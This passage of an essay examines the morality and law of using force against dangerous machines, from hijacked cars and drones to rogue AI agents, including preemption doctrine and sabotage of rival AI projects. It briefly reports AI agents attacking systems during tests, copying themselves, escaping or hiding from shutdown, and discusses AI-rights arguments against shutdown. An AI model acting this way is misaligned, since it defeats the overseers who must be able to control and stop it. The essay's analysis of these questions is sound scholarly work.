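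In the third case, a hijacker is steering a driverless car, with an innocent passenger inside, towards a crowd. In peacetime the police must first try whatever is likely to spare her, such as a remote stop, a barrier or a spike strip. The law is much less clear if the only remaining option is a shot that will probably kill her. Under the German judgment of 2006, the state could not deliberately kill an innocent passenger to save people outside.

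The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible about putting hostages at risk. *Finogenov v Russia* (2011) concerned a siege in a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces pumped in a narcotic gas to disable the attackers. More than 120 hostages died. The court accepted the decision to use gas but condemned the poor planning of the rescue, including the medical care. However, the Russian forces were trying to save the same people they put at risk, so the judgment only weakly supports sacrificing a passenger to save a crowd. If the passenger would die in the crash anyway, stopping the car violently may also be her best chance of survival.

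In a war, the car could become a military objective because the hijacker was using it as a weapon. The passenger would remain a civilian, and the soldiers would have to count the harm they expected to cause her.

### Innocent threats

The passenger's case raises an old question in moral philosophy, whether you may kill someone who threatens you through no fault of his own. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, considers three cases. In the first, a man who hates you chases you across a meadow in a truck, and you can survive only by blowing up the truck with him in it. In the second, the driver is innocent because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In the third, a villain pushes a man off a cliff above you. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. You can save yourself by moving an awning, but that will send him onto the road below and kill him.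 Thomson thinks you may kill the man in all three cases.

She gives the same explanation for all three cases. You have a right that each man not kill you, and he will violate it unless you kill him, so he has no right that you not kill him. On this account, a person can violate a right without being at fault, and even without doing anything, as the falling man does.

Critics reply that a falling stone would then violate rights too, which sounds absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Thomson's supporters can limit her account to moral agents, which excludes stones. But it is still hard to see how a man who is merely falling can wrong anyone.

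In 1994, Michael Otsuka rejected Thomson's conclusion that you may kill the falling man to save yourself. He argued that the man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, so if you may not kill a bystander to save yourself, you may not kill him either. Otsuka requires only that the person be responsible for the danger, even if they are not to blame for it. In an example that he later repeated, you reach out to shake a foreign dignitary's hand, and someone secretly projects a hologram of a pistol onto yours. She reasonably believes you are about to shoot her and draws a gun. She is blameless, but she is responsible for choosing to shoot, so on Otsuka's view you may defend yourself.

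McMahan (2005) develops a similar account in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. A person is *liable* to defensive harm if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, and harming a liable person within limits doesn't wrong them. His best-known example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is blameless, but she chose to set a dangerous object moving for her own purposes, knowing there was a tiny risk. If one of them has to die, McMahan thinks it is fairer that she does. A falling boulder or a charging tiger can harm people without wronging them, because neither is responsible for anything.

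Many philosophers think that choosing to drive is too slight a reason for someone to lose their protection against being killed. Seth Lazar points out that the pedestrian also chose to go out, knowing that cars sometimes crash. Others believe that only a blameworthy attacker loses this protection.

| What is about to kill you | Only the blameworthy are liable | Thomson's account | McMahan's account |
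|---|---|---|---|
| A driver who hates you | You may kill him | You may kill him | You may kill him |
| A careful driver whose car fails | Not liable | You may kill her | You may kill her |
| A man falling from a cliff | Not liable | You may kill him | Not liable |
| A machine with nobody aboard | You may destroy it | You may destroy it | You may destroy it |

The disagreements in the table are all about whether a *person* has lost a right. If a machine has no rights to lose, destroying a drone does not wrong *the drone*, whether it is malfunctioning, hijacked or following its own plan.

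The theories conflict again once people are involved. The passenger in the hijacked car is a bystander by Thomson's definition, even though she is inside the car, because she hasn't caused the danger. In a similar example of Thomson's, you can save yourself from a runaway trolley only by blowing it up, which would also kill a man standing beside the track. She thinks you may not do this. McMahan's account may give the passenger less protection. If she ordered the car for her own convenience, knowing that such cars occasionally fail, she resembles the careful driver in some respects. But she was not steering, and the hijacker is far more responsible, so it would be harsh to treat her as liable.

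McMahan's reasoning is more convincing when applied to the machine's owner. Someone who flies a heavy drone over a town for profit has chosen to impose a small risk on everyone below. If the drone fails, it is fair for the owner to lose it rather than for a stranger to be hurt. An AI developer's liability depends on what it did. McMahan doesn't hold a mother liable for her son's crimes, because having a child is not the right sort of cause. Training agents to break into computers is much more like driving, since the developer can foresee the kind of harm that may follow.

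### What necessity and proportionality still require

Defensive force also has to be necessary and proportionate. Necessity usually means choosing the least harmful effective option, with harm to people who are liable to it counting for less. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a defender should break the attacker's arm rather than cause a smaller injury to a bystander. Damage to a machine without rights counts for even less, so the police should prefer to wreck a million-dollar drone if the alternative is a serious injury to a stranger.

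If killing a human attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has a 70 per cent chance, the defender may have to accept the lower chance and break the arm. Defenders owe a drone no such restraint. If a net has a 70 per cent chance of stopping it and a missile has a 90 per cent chance, the crew should choose between them only by comparing the danger to people, including the danger from debris and misses.

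A defender may also be responsible for having too few options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who destroys his own stun gun and then claims he had to use a pistol. A government that buys missiles but no nets, despite years of drone flights over its stadiums, is in a similar position. Its crew may have no better choice at the time, but the government can't claim the resulting harm was unavoidable.

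McMahan divides proportionality into two parts. "Narrow" proportionality limits how much harm may be done to people who are liable to it. The limit depends on how severe and how likely the threatened harm is and, apparently, on how culpable the attacker is. When the machine is empty, this limit applies to nobody. "Wide" proportionality limits how much harm may be done to everyone else, and it is much stricter. People under the debris keep their rights, so the good achieved must be considerably greater than the harm done to them.

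This standard is stricter than the rule for firing over people, which allows a shot whenever it reduces the expected number of deaths. In the earlier example of an armed drone, a shot saved 0.35 lives on average and killed 0.038 people through debris and misses, a ratio of about nine to one, which satisfies almost any standard. If the drone would kill only 0.06 people on average, the shot would save 0.042 lives and still kill 0.038 people, and the simpler rule would allow it. Someone who demanded five lives saved for each life lost, as in the usual version of the trolley problem, would fire only if the drone was expected to kill at least 0.27 people. Nobody has established that five to one is the right ratio, but the choice of ratio can change whether a shot is allowed.

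The simple rule is easier to defend when the same people share the benefits and the risks. Thomson mentions a solution to the trolley problem based on a decision made before anyone knows who will be in danger. If everyone in a city faces the same risk from drones and from debris, a policy that reduces total deaths makes each of them safer. The argument fails for people like the homeowner in Erbil, who live where interceptions keep happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common view that people harmed for the greater good deserve compensation, and the homeowner has a strong claim to it.

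It is less clear whether the source of the threat should matter. Some philosophers would accept more harm to bystanders when rescuing victims from an arsonist's fire than from one started by lightning, because the arsonist also wrongs the victims. By that reasoning, a crew could accept more danger from falling debris when shooting at an enemy's drone than at a lost one carrying the same bomb. The people below would have good reason to object, since the debris is equally dangerous to them either way. Thomson leaves open how far her conclusions apply in war, where much more may be at stake than the lives immediately in danger.

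### Does an empty machine make it too easy to fire?

Having nobody aboard makes it easier to justify firing early, on weaker evidence. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is approaching a town, and an attack would kill ten people. The defenders are certain to hit the aircraft if they fire, but the wreckage will kill 0.05 people on average. If the aircraft is a drone, firing saves lives overall once the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5 per cent. If it is a light aeroplane with two people aboard, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent, even if the attackers' own deaths count for nothing. With a drone, waiting for better evidence may protect only somebody's property, rather than the people aboard.

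This argument is strong when the defenders know that the aircraft is empty, but radar operators often don't know. If the "drone" has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an airliner carrying 200 people, the expected deaths from firing rise from 0.05 to 0.25, and the threshold for firing rises to 2.5 per cent. The Patriot crew in 2003 killed two airmen because they mistook their aircraft for a missile.

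A lower threshold also means more shots, and therefore more mistakes. At El Paso, the laser's target was apparently a party balloon. The same officers probably would not have fired so readily if they had thought someone was aboard. Each mistake may do little harm, but firing habitually at uncertain targets makes it more likely that one will eventually have people in it. Better information would help. "Self-Defense Against Robots," by A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo, identifies seven legal problems that arise from uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do, according to the University of Miami School of Law. Its proposed remedies include a ban on arming robots and a requirement that robots give clearer notice of their capabilities.

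Critics also worry about escalation, since a government that would hesitate to kill a foreign pilot may readily shoot at a foreign drone. In the best-known example, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike a short time before it was due to begin. He said the 150 deaths he had been told to expect would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Iranian commanders claimed they had deliberately spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. The absence of a crew probably made Iran more willing to fire, but it also made the United States less willing to retaliate. One incident can't show which effect is usually stronger, and the loss of the drone still nearly led the United States to bomb Iran.

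### An AI with interests of its own

Everything so far has assumed that the machine doesn't matter for its own sake. A minority of philosophers and lawyers think some AI systems may come to matter in this way. *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, argues that if AI systems had interests that mattered morally, confining, deceiving, altering or shutting them down would raise the kind of ethical questions raised by doing these things to humans or animals. It concludes that there is a moderately strong tension between keeping people safe and treating AI systems well, and recommends looking for measures that do both.

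*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, bases its case for AI rights on human safety. An AI whose aims conflict with people's has a reason to attack first if it expects them to shut it down, and people who expect that attack have a reason to shut it down sooner. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides would gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict. Froomkin and Colangelo also end by considering what the law of self-defence might imply about a robot's right not to be harmed.

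The main objection is that nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system can suffer, and a system trained on human writing can talk convincingly about its feelings without having any. The proposal for legal rights also carries a practical risk, because an AI that could own property could use it to buy computers and influence. The bargain would work only if the AI valued what it could gain by trading and people could enforce the contracts. Even the view's supporters have little reason to apply it to the steering software in a Shahed drone.

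Even if an AI had moral status, defending against it would usually be permissible. People have full rights, and most moral theories still allow a victim to kill a murderous attacker. An AI that was responsible for its attack could be killed on the same grounds. If it could suffer but was not responsible for its actions, it would resemble McMahan's tiger, which people may shoot to save a life but shouldn't hurt needlessly. The case would be much harder if a hijacker had turned an AI with a person's full rights into a weapon, because the AI, like Thomson's drugged driver, would not be responsible for the attack. On Otsuka's and McMahan's accounts, killing it to save one person would be wrong.

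The practical difference would mostly be in what counts as necessary. Defenders would have to pause an AI rather than delete it when both were equally safe. OpenAI's response in July 2026 left the main model intact. Keeping a secure copy takes few resources, and investigators have their own reasons to want one. Destroying every copy would need a stronger justification, such as a serious risk that someone would steal the weights and run the model again.

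## May a state strike before the machine attacks?

A country that waits for a dangerous machine to attack may lose its only chance to stop it, but striking first may destroy something harmless or start a war with the machine's owner. Force is preemptive when used against an imminent attack and preventive when used against a danger that may arise later, though politicians often call both "preemptive".

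The difference matters most across borders. A state that shoots down a drone over its own city is policing its own airspace and rarely has to justify this to other countries as self-defence. It does need that justification if it bombs the drone's launch site or a data centre in another country.

### The *Caroline* and the UN Charter

On 29 December 1837, a militia from British Canada crossed into the United States and seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers used to supply Canadian rebels. The raiders set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Two people died, as Wright recalled in his 2017 *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, which set out the British government's view of self-defence.

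Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also required the raiders to have done nothing "unreasonable or excessive". *The Law of the Day* divides his test into necessity, proportionality and imminence. According to Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020), lawyers have since used the formula both to condemn Germany's invasion of Norway and to defend broad claims made during the War on Terror.

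A rogue machine is more like the *Caroline* than like an invading army. Private people ran the boat, and the American government had not sent it. Forcese's *Impasse* opens with the complaint that the authorities were "either unwilling or unable" to prevent aggression against Canada. Governments still use that argument. The boat wasn't attacking anyone when the British burned it, so the raid doesn't fit well with the strict formula it produced.

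Since 1945 the main rule has been the United Nations Charter, which forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". A state that uses this right must report immediately to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Lawyers disagree about whether "if an armed attack occurs" rules out acting before the attack, or whether "inherent right" keeps the older rule from the *Caroline* in force.

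### Four answers to "how early?"

The British lawyer Ian Brownlie argued in 1963 that the UN Charter allows self-defence only after an armed attack has occurred. This rule makes it harder for a government to start a war and call it defence, but it can still allow a state to act before it is hit. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein argued that an attack begins once the attacker has irreversibly committed itself, so the United States could lawfully have intercepted the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor. By that reasoning, an attack drone on its way to a city is already an attack, even if it is 100 kilometres away.

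Britain and many other states hold that Article 51 also covers an imminent attack. Australia's attorney-general took the same position in April 2017, according to the University of Queensland's *Developments in international law*. "Imminent" is hard to define when the enemy is a small group of terrorists with no army to mass on a border.

In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British foreign ministry, proposed that a government deciding whether to strike first should consider how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be later chances to stop it with less harm to others. Wright adopted these factors for the British government and turned them into questions for officials, including whether this could be their "last clear opportunity" to act. Officials don't need to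 know where an attack will happen or what form it will take if they have a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one.

This approach moves the decision from the last moment before the attack to the last moment when defence is feasible, which may be months earlier. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”* criticised the speech for not distinguishing between two very different readings of imminence. Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* objected that an imminent attack must be specific and identifiable. Wright did say that Britain may not use force to "prevent a threat from materialising in the first place".

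The American government had already gone past that limit. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy, proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* noted that President Bush's cover letter promised action against threats "before they are fully formed". The strategy called this preemption, but most of what it proposed was preventive force.

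Wright and the White House both accept uncertainty about when and where an attack will come. But Wright requires clear evidence that someone is planning and directing attacks, while the American strategy could apply to an enemy that is only acquiring the means to attack. In March 2003, six months after publishing the strategy, the United States led an invasion of Iraq, largely over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

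### What changes when the attacker is a machine

On Brownlie's reading, it is doubtful that an accident counts as an armed attack, so a malfunctioning machine might never justify self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered whether Iran had aimed mines and a missile specifically at American ships. The drone that crashed in Zagreb carried a bomb, but if someone launched it at another target and its landing system failed, nobody was attacking Croatia.

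In one respect, imminence is easier to judge for a drone than for an AI agent, because a drone's speed and course give an arrival time. If radar detects a propeller-driven drone 10 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, defenders have 200 seconds to respond, which is close to "no moment for deliberation". An AI agent has no course to plot, and people may discover that it is dangerous only from something it has already done.

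The best time to act against an AI that copies itself is the first day, when there are the fewest copies but also the least evidence. An official who considered only Bethlehem's factor about the last good opportunity to act could therefore justify striking almost any spreading program at once. His factor about less harmful alternatives rules this out in most cases, since an owner or a host country can usually disconnect a computer. OpenAI, for example, ended its agents' attack on Hugging Face by stopping its tests.

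The 2002 US National Security Strategy addressed enemies who wanted dangerous weapons. A rogue machine may have no enemy directing it, so a preventive strike could hit a country whose only connection to the danger is that the machine is there.

### Who answers for the machine?

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the rules for when a state is responsible for an act. A state is responsible for what its own forces and officials do, even if they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private people do under its direction or control, and for acts it later adopts as its own. A state whose air force loses control of an armed drone therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the drone. But an American company's AI agent doesn't act for the American government unless officials direct it. Australia says such an agent broke into its health data portal, but the break-in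 was probably not legally an act of the United States.

A government can still be at fault for doing nothing. In 1946, mines, which are among the simplest machines that attack without a human operator, badly damaged two British warships in Albanian waters and killed dozens of sailors. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible, without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court also ruled against Britain for later sweeping the mines without Albania's permission, even though British sailors had been killed.

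Some governments claim a right to act when the host state is "unable or unwilling" to stop an attack from its territory. Wright accepted this claim for attacks by terrorists, and *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* describes the test as accepted by "some States and commentators". In 2016, more than 200 international lawyers signed a plea rejecting parts of the argument. They objected that a state's inability to suppress terrorists does not by itself justify bombing it without its consent. Powerful states would also usually be the ones deciding that weaker states had failed.

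The objection is even stronger for machines. Suppose an AI agent attacks hospitals in one country from servers in another, and the second country is trying to remove it but can't. That country is "unable", but it is also a victim. Bombing its servers would further harm people the agent has already hurt, so it would be better to offer engineers. Wright accepted that force against terrorists isn't necessary if police measures would be enough, and the equivalent for an AI agent is to ask the host and the company to switch it off.

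Necessity, a different legal argument, may fit accidents better. It excuses a state for breaking a rule when doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. In March 1967, the Liberian-registered oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began leaking its cargo. After attempts to save the ship failed, British aircraft bombed the abandoned wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission later gave the bombing as an example of necessity.

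Necessity requires a danger, but not an attacker or an intention. It might excuse a government that deletes a rogue agent from a foreign server without permission, if the deletion does no serious harm to the host. But it can't excuse aggression, so it would be a weak defence for a missile strike on another country.

### Hostile intent without a mind

A crew on watch follows rules of engagement. American standing rules let forces defend themselves against a hostile act, which is an attack, or hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent use of force. "Imminent" doesn't have to mean immediate. The people on the spot judge intent from everything they know at the time.

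Defenders have to infer intent from behaviour. An aircraft looks more threatening if it heads for something valuable, dives towards it, turns off its transponder, jams the defenders' radar or ignores warnings. In relying on most of these signs, defenders assume that a person is making choices. A pilot who ignores three radio warnings gives them reason for suspicion, but a drone that has lost its link can't answer, and it may be flying straight at the base because it is programmed to land there.

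The crew would do better to predict a machine's behaviour than to infer its intent. They can estimate where it will be in a minute, what it carries and how much harm it could do there. Pushing the drone off course gives some evidence, because one that turns back towards a power station is more worrying than one that drifts away. But a harmless survey drone's autopilot would also return it to its route.

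Crews can use milder measures on weaker evidence. Under section 130i, American troops can act against a drone that threatens the safety or security of a protected site without having to establish hostile intent. Northern Command had not established hostile intent when it jammed the drones over a strategic base in February 2026. This is reasonable for jamming, as long as it doesn't endanger other aircraft, because if the crew is mistaken, usually somebody just loses a drone. Bombing the suspected operator would require far better evidence.

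### Why most alarms are false

Even a good test for hostile drones will mostly flag harmless ones if hostile drones are rare. If 10 of 1,000 unidentified drones are hostile, a test that catches 90 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 9 hostile drones and about 50 harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
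| Not flagged | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged drones are hostile, or about 15 per cent. In general, if a share *b* of the drones is hostile, the test catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the chance that a flagged drone is hostile is:

*bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *b*. If 900 of the 1,000 drones were hostile, as they might be over Kyiv during a raid, about 99 per cent of the drones flagged by the same test would be hostile. A crew trained in a war could therefore make many mistakes at home with equipment that had worked very well there.

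A second test with the same error rates helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Applied to the flagged drones, it leaves about 8 hostile and 2 or 3 harmless ones, so about 77 per cent of the drones flagged twice are hostile, but nearly 2 of the original 10 hostile drones are now missed. The improvement is much smaller if both tests make the same mistakes, as two people watching from the same field often do.

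The American drone sightings of late 2024 are a real case of mass false alarm. They began in New Jersey in mid-November and spread to other states. Federal investigators looked at more than 5,000 reports, found no evidence of a threat to the public, and attributed most sightings to authorised drones, crewed aircraft and other routine objects. The test above would still flag 250 of 5,000 objects if none of them was hostile.

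Many of the reported drones were crewed aircraft. Coast Guard officers reported drones around one of their boats, but documents from the Transportation Security Administration later identified them as airliners lining up to land at John F. Kennedy airport. A medical helicopter could not reach a car-crash victim because of three supposed drones, which were aircraft approaching a small airport. They seemed to hover because they were flying straight towards the observers on the ground. A drone reported to be spraying grey mist was a propeller plane with condensation trailing from its wingtips. Larry Hogan, a former governor of Maryland, filmed what he thought were large drones over his house, but several people recognised the constellation Orion in his footage.

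Shooting at everything suspicious could have been disastrous. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, that each hostile drone would kill ten people and debris from each shot kills 0.05 people on average. If defenders hit all 58 or so flagged objects, they save 90 people from the nine hostile drones, and debris kills about three. But if one of the harmless objects is an airliner with 200 people aboard, they kill more people than they save.

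Ignoring the reports would also have been a mistake. Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, had six drone incursions in December 2024, and an Air Force base in Ohio closed its airspace because of small drones. Federal officers arrested a man for flying a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base. These flights were unauthorised, but none is known to have been an attack. The sensible response to a doubtful sighting is to gather more evidence while the object is too far away to do harm, for example by checking flight records or sending an aircraft to look.

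The same arithmetic is more worrying when a government is deciding whether to strike another country. If it attacked whenever its test gave a warning, about five in six strikes would hit someone who posed no danger, and any strike could start a war.

### Walzer, Luban, and Buchanan and Keohane

The American philosopher Michael Walzer thought the *Caroline* formula too strict and the doctrine of preventive war too permissive. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat". He required that the enemy show an intent to injure, that it be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and that waiting greatly increase the risk. His main example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

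Two of Walzer's three conditions apply fairly well to machines. A drone can be armed and on its way, and waiting can make a spreading AI much harder to stop. The third, intent, is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents wrote down some of their reasoning, which is more evidence than an enemy government usually provides, but only the company could read it at the time, and an AI's written reasoning may not match what it does.

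Walzer requires intent because a first strike kills people who have not yet harmed anyone, and a government's fear of what they might do later doesn't justify killing them. Destroying an unoccupied machine wrongs no one in this way. The machine lacks even the claim against attack that an innocent threat (a person who endangers others through no fault of their own) would have. Intent therefore matters much less when the strike hits only the machine. It matters again when technicians, guards or neighbours are likely to die, because they may not intend any harm.

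David Luban, an American philosopher of law, argued in 2004 that allowing every state to wage preventive war would give rivals a reason to attack first. Each would have grounds to attack the other, and both would know it. Governments would also make more mistakes, since distant threats are hard to judge. Luban would still allow preventive war against a rogue state whose militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing arsenal make it very likely to attack.

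Luban's spiral of mutual fear arises between the target and the country where a malfunctioning drone is based, but not between the target and the drone, which can't respond to a doctrine of striking first. An AI system with its own aims might also read the doctrine and hide sooner. Luban's exception is no easier to apply to a new AI, which has no record or ideology to judge. Officials could study how it behaved in tests, but they would know far less about it than about a government they had watched for decades.

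In 2004, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that preventive force could sometimes be right, and concentrated on making the people who decide to use it accountable. Under their proposal, a government that wanted to strike would present its evidence to the Security Council. After a strike, an impartial body would check whether the evidence had been accurate, and a state that had attacked without good reason would face penalties. If a veto blocked the council, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies under similar conditions.

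This proposal applies best when the target is an AI instead of a state, because it addresses the faults of human decision-makers. A government can exaggerate the danger from an AI as easily as the danger from a dictator. The weakness is that review takes time, and no council could examine the evidence while a drone crossed a city or an agent spread overnight. States could still require an investigation afterwards. The government that acted would have to keep its evidence, including samples of the AI where this was safe, which is harder if the strike destroyed the computers.

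A state isn't justified in striking a machine earlier just because the machine can be neither deterred nor persuaded. The White House strategy argued for earlier strikes on those grounds against terrorists who welcome death. Threats can't stop such a machine, but that doesn't make it more likely to attack, just as a loose boulder isn't more likely to fall on someone because it can't be deterred. The state can still block the machine, disconnect it or move people away. The owner, the developer and the host government can all be persuaded if they can be identified, which was the main difficulty for the participants in RAND's exercise.

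### The drone, the launch site and the factory

A strike is easiest to justify against a drone already flying at people. Even a strict reader of Article 51 who accepts Dinstein's point could treat the drone's flight as an attack in progress. The defenders can also see roughly when it will arrive, and nobody is aboard.

People work at a launch site, which may be in another country. During a war, the site is usually a lawful military objective. Before the first attack, a government needs evidence that the people there are preparing to launch, and the number of drones parked at the site isn't enough. The government may have very little time to act. The trucks that Ukraine used against the Russian bomber bases could have passed for ordinary lorries until the drones flew out. If a drone has merely lost its link, its launch site poses no threat, and the people there are the most likely to regain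 control.

A strike on a factory is almost always preventive unless a war has already begun, because the factory's products may not be used for months, or ever. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet started operating, and called the attack self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned it. The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the bombing had pushed Iraq into a secret nuclear weapons programme. Destroying a drone factory could similarly push production into secrecy, and drones are much easier than reactors to build in small, scattered workshops.

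If AI agents took over a factory, as in RAND's scenario, the owner or the local government could cut off its electricity and deliveries. An outside government would have a case for bombing it only if neither of them could do this and the factory was about to produce something deadly.

### Data centres in the war with Iran

Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Shahed drones hit two of the centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, causing fires and power failures. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Moffet and Travers (2026) write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that this is believed to be the first direct military attack on a giant American cloud company.

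The strikes badly damaged two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Customers lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, reports that later attacks did more damage in Bahrain and that Amazon expected full repairs to take months. SMEX also cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

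The Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks and cited the centres' support for American military and intelligence networks. Iran did not say that it was stopping a dangerous AI. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies, raise its enemies' costs and use up their air-defence missiles.

Lawyers have mostly asked whether the data centres were lawful targets once the war had begun. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't make a data centre a military objective, because it qualifies only if armed forces are using that particular building or are about to use it. Just Security found no public evidence that any armed force used these centres, and noted that the Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data inside the United States.

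Iranian state television reported that the strike's aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. That aim would make the strike unlawful, since an attacker must check the target first and treat a doubtful one as civilian. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (*Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, 2026) that the target was "very likely" purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful, but Just Security said the public facts did not allow a definitive judgment.

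Governments disagree about how to treat a data centre when only some of its servers are military. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a target and that an attacker doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers inside. The ICRC and many others think the attacker must count that damage, and must use a more precise method if one is feasible, such as a cyber operation against the military servers. This disagreement would matter a great deal if a rogue AI shared a building with hospital records. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also raises the open questions of whether the data itself can be a lawful target and when staff lose their protection from attack.

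None of this settles whether a state may strike a data centre first, in peacetime, because of the AI inside it. Just Security deliberately left out whether Iran had a right to use force at all.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage a rival's AI project before it can threaten them. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to act against a rival that is racing to build an AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything, because the rival would endanger every country if it lost control of the AI and might be able to dominate the others if it kept control.

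They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to wreck its project. The measures form a ladder:

1. Spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant.
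4. Physical strikes on either.
5. Wider attacks, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary and want states to develop better cyberattacks as an alternative. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each step of escalation means, and allowing inspections so that nobody destroys a centre that only runs consumer services. A country could try to bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

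The Gulf strikes support one part of their case, because a few drones disabled much of a commercial cloud region for weeks. The strikes are weaker evidence that force would stop a dangerous AI. A developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, and an AI that has already escaped may be running elsewhere.

Detection is a more basic problem. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Satellites can detect a nuclear launch within minutes, but they cannot see a new training method that may make an AI project dangerous. If 1 project in 100 is dangerous and spies have a test as accurate as the one for drones, about 85 per cent of their warnings will be false. Inspections would help, but a country that thinks it is about to win has little reason to let inspectors in.

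Potential targets of sabotage would also have false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which gives saboteurs cover. It also means that a government whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may suspect an attack and retaliate.

This creates a risk of escalation. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. A state that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but a state that turns to sabotage has to act on a prediction, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. A published escalation ladder may reduce misunderstandings, but it won't help much if the target thinks the first cyberattack is the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that states already have these fears and these weapons, so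 they should agree on limits. That is a good reason to talk, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable.

Legally, a missile strike on a rival's data centre in peacetime would almost certainly be preventive force. No armed attack would have occurred, and an AI under development usually poses no imminent threat. The strike would probably fail even Wright's broad test, which is based on evidence that someone is planning and directing attacks, because a laboratory about to lose control by accident isn't planning one. The defence of necessity fits an accident better, but it can't excuse aggression. The UN Charter also forbids *threats* of force, which is a problem for a system that relies on them. Spying and minor sabotage are harder to classify because lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force, but sabotage could still violate the other country's sovereignty.

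Hendrycks and colleagues also briefly mention joint off-switches. These avoid most of the legal problems, because a country that agrees in advance to let others help shut down its data centres has consented, so using the switch on the agreed terms is not an attack. The countries would still have to trust each other not to use it for commercial advantage, and a switch on declared data centres could not shut down a secret one.
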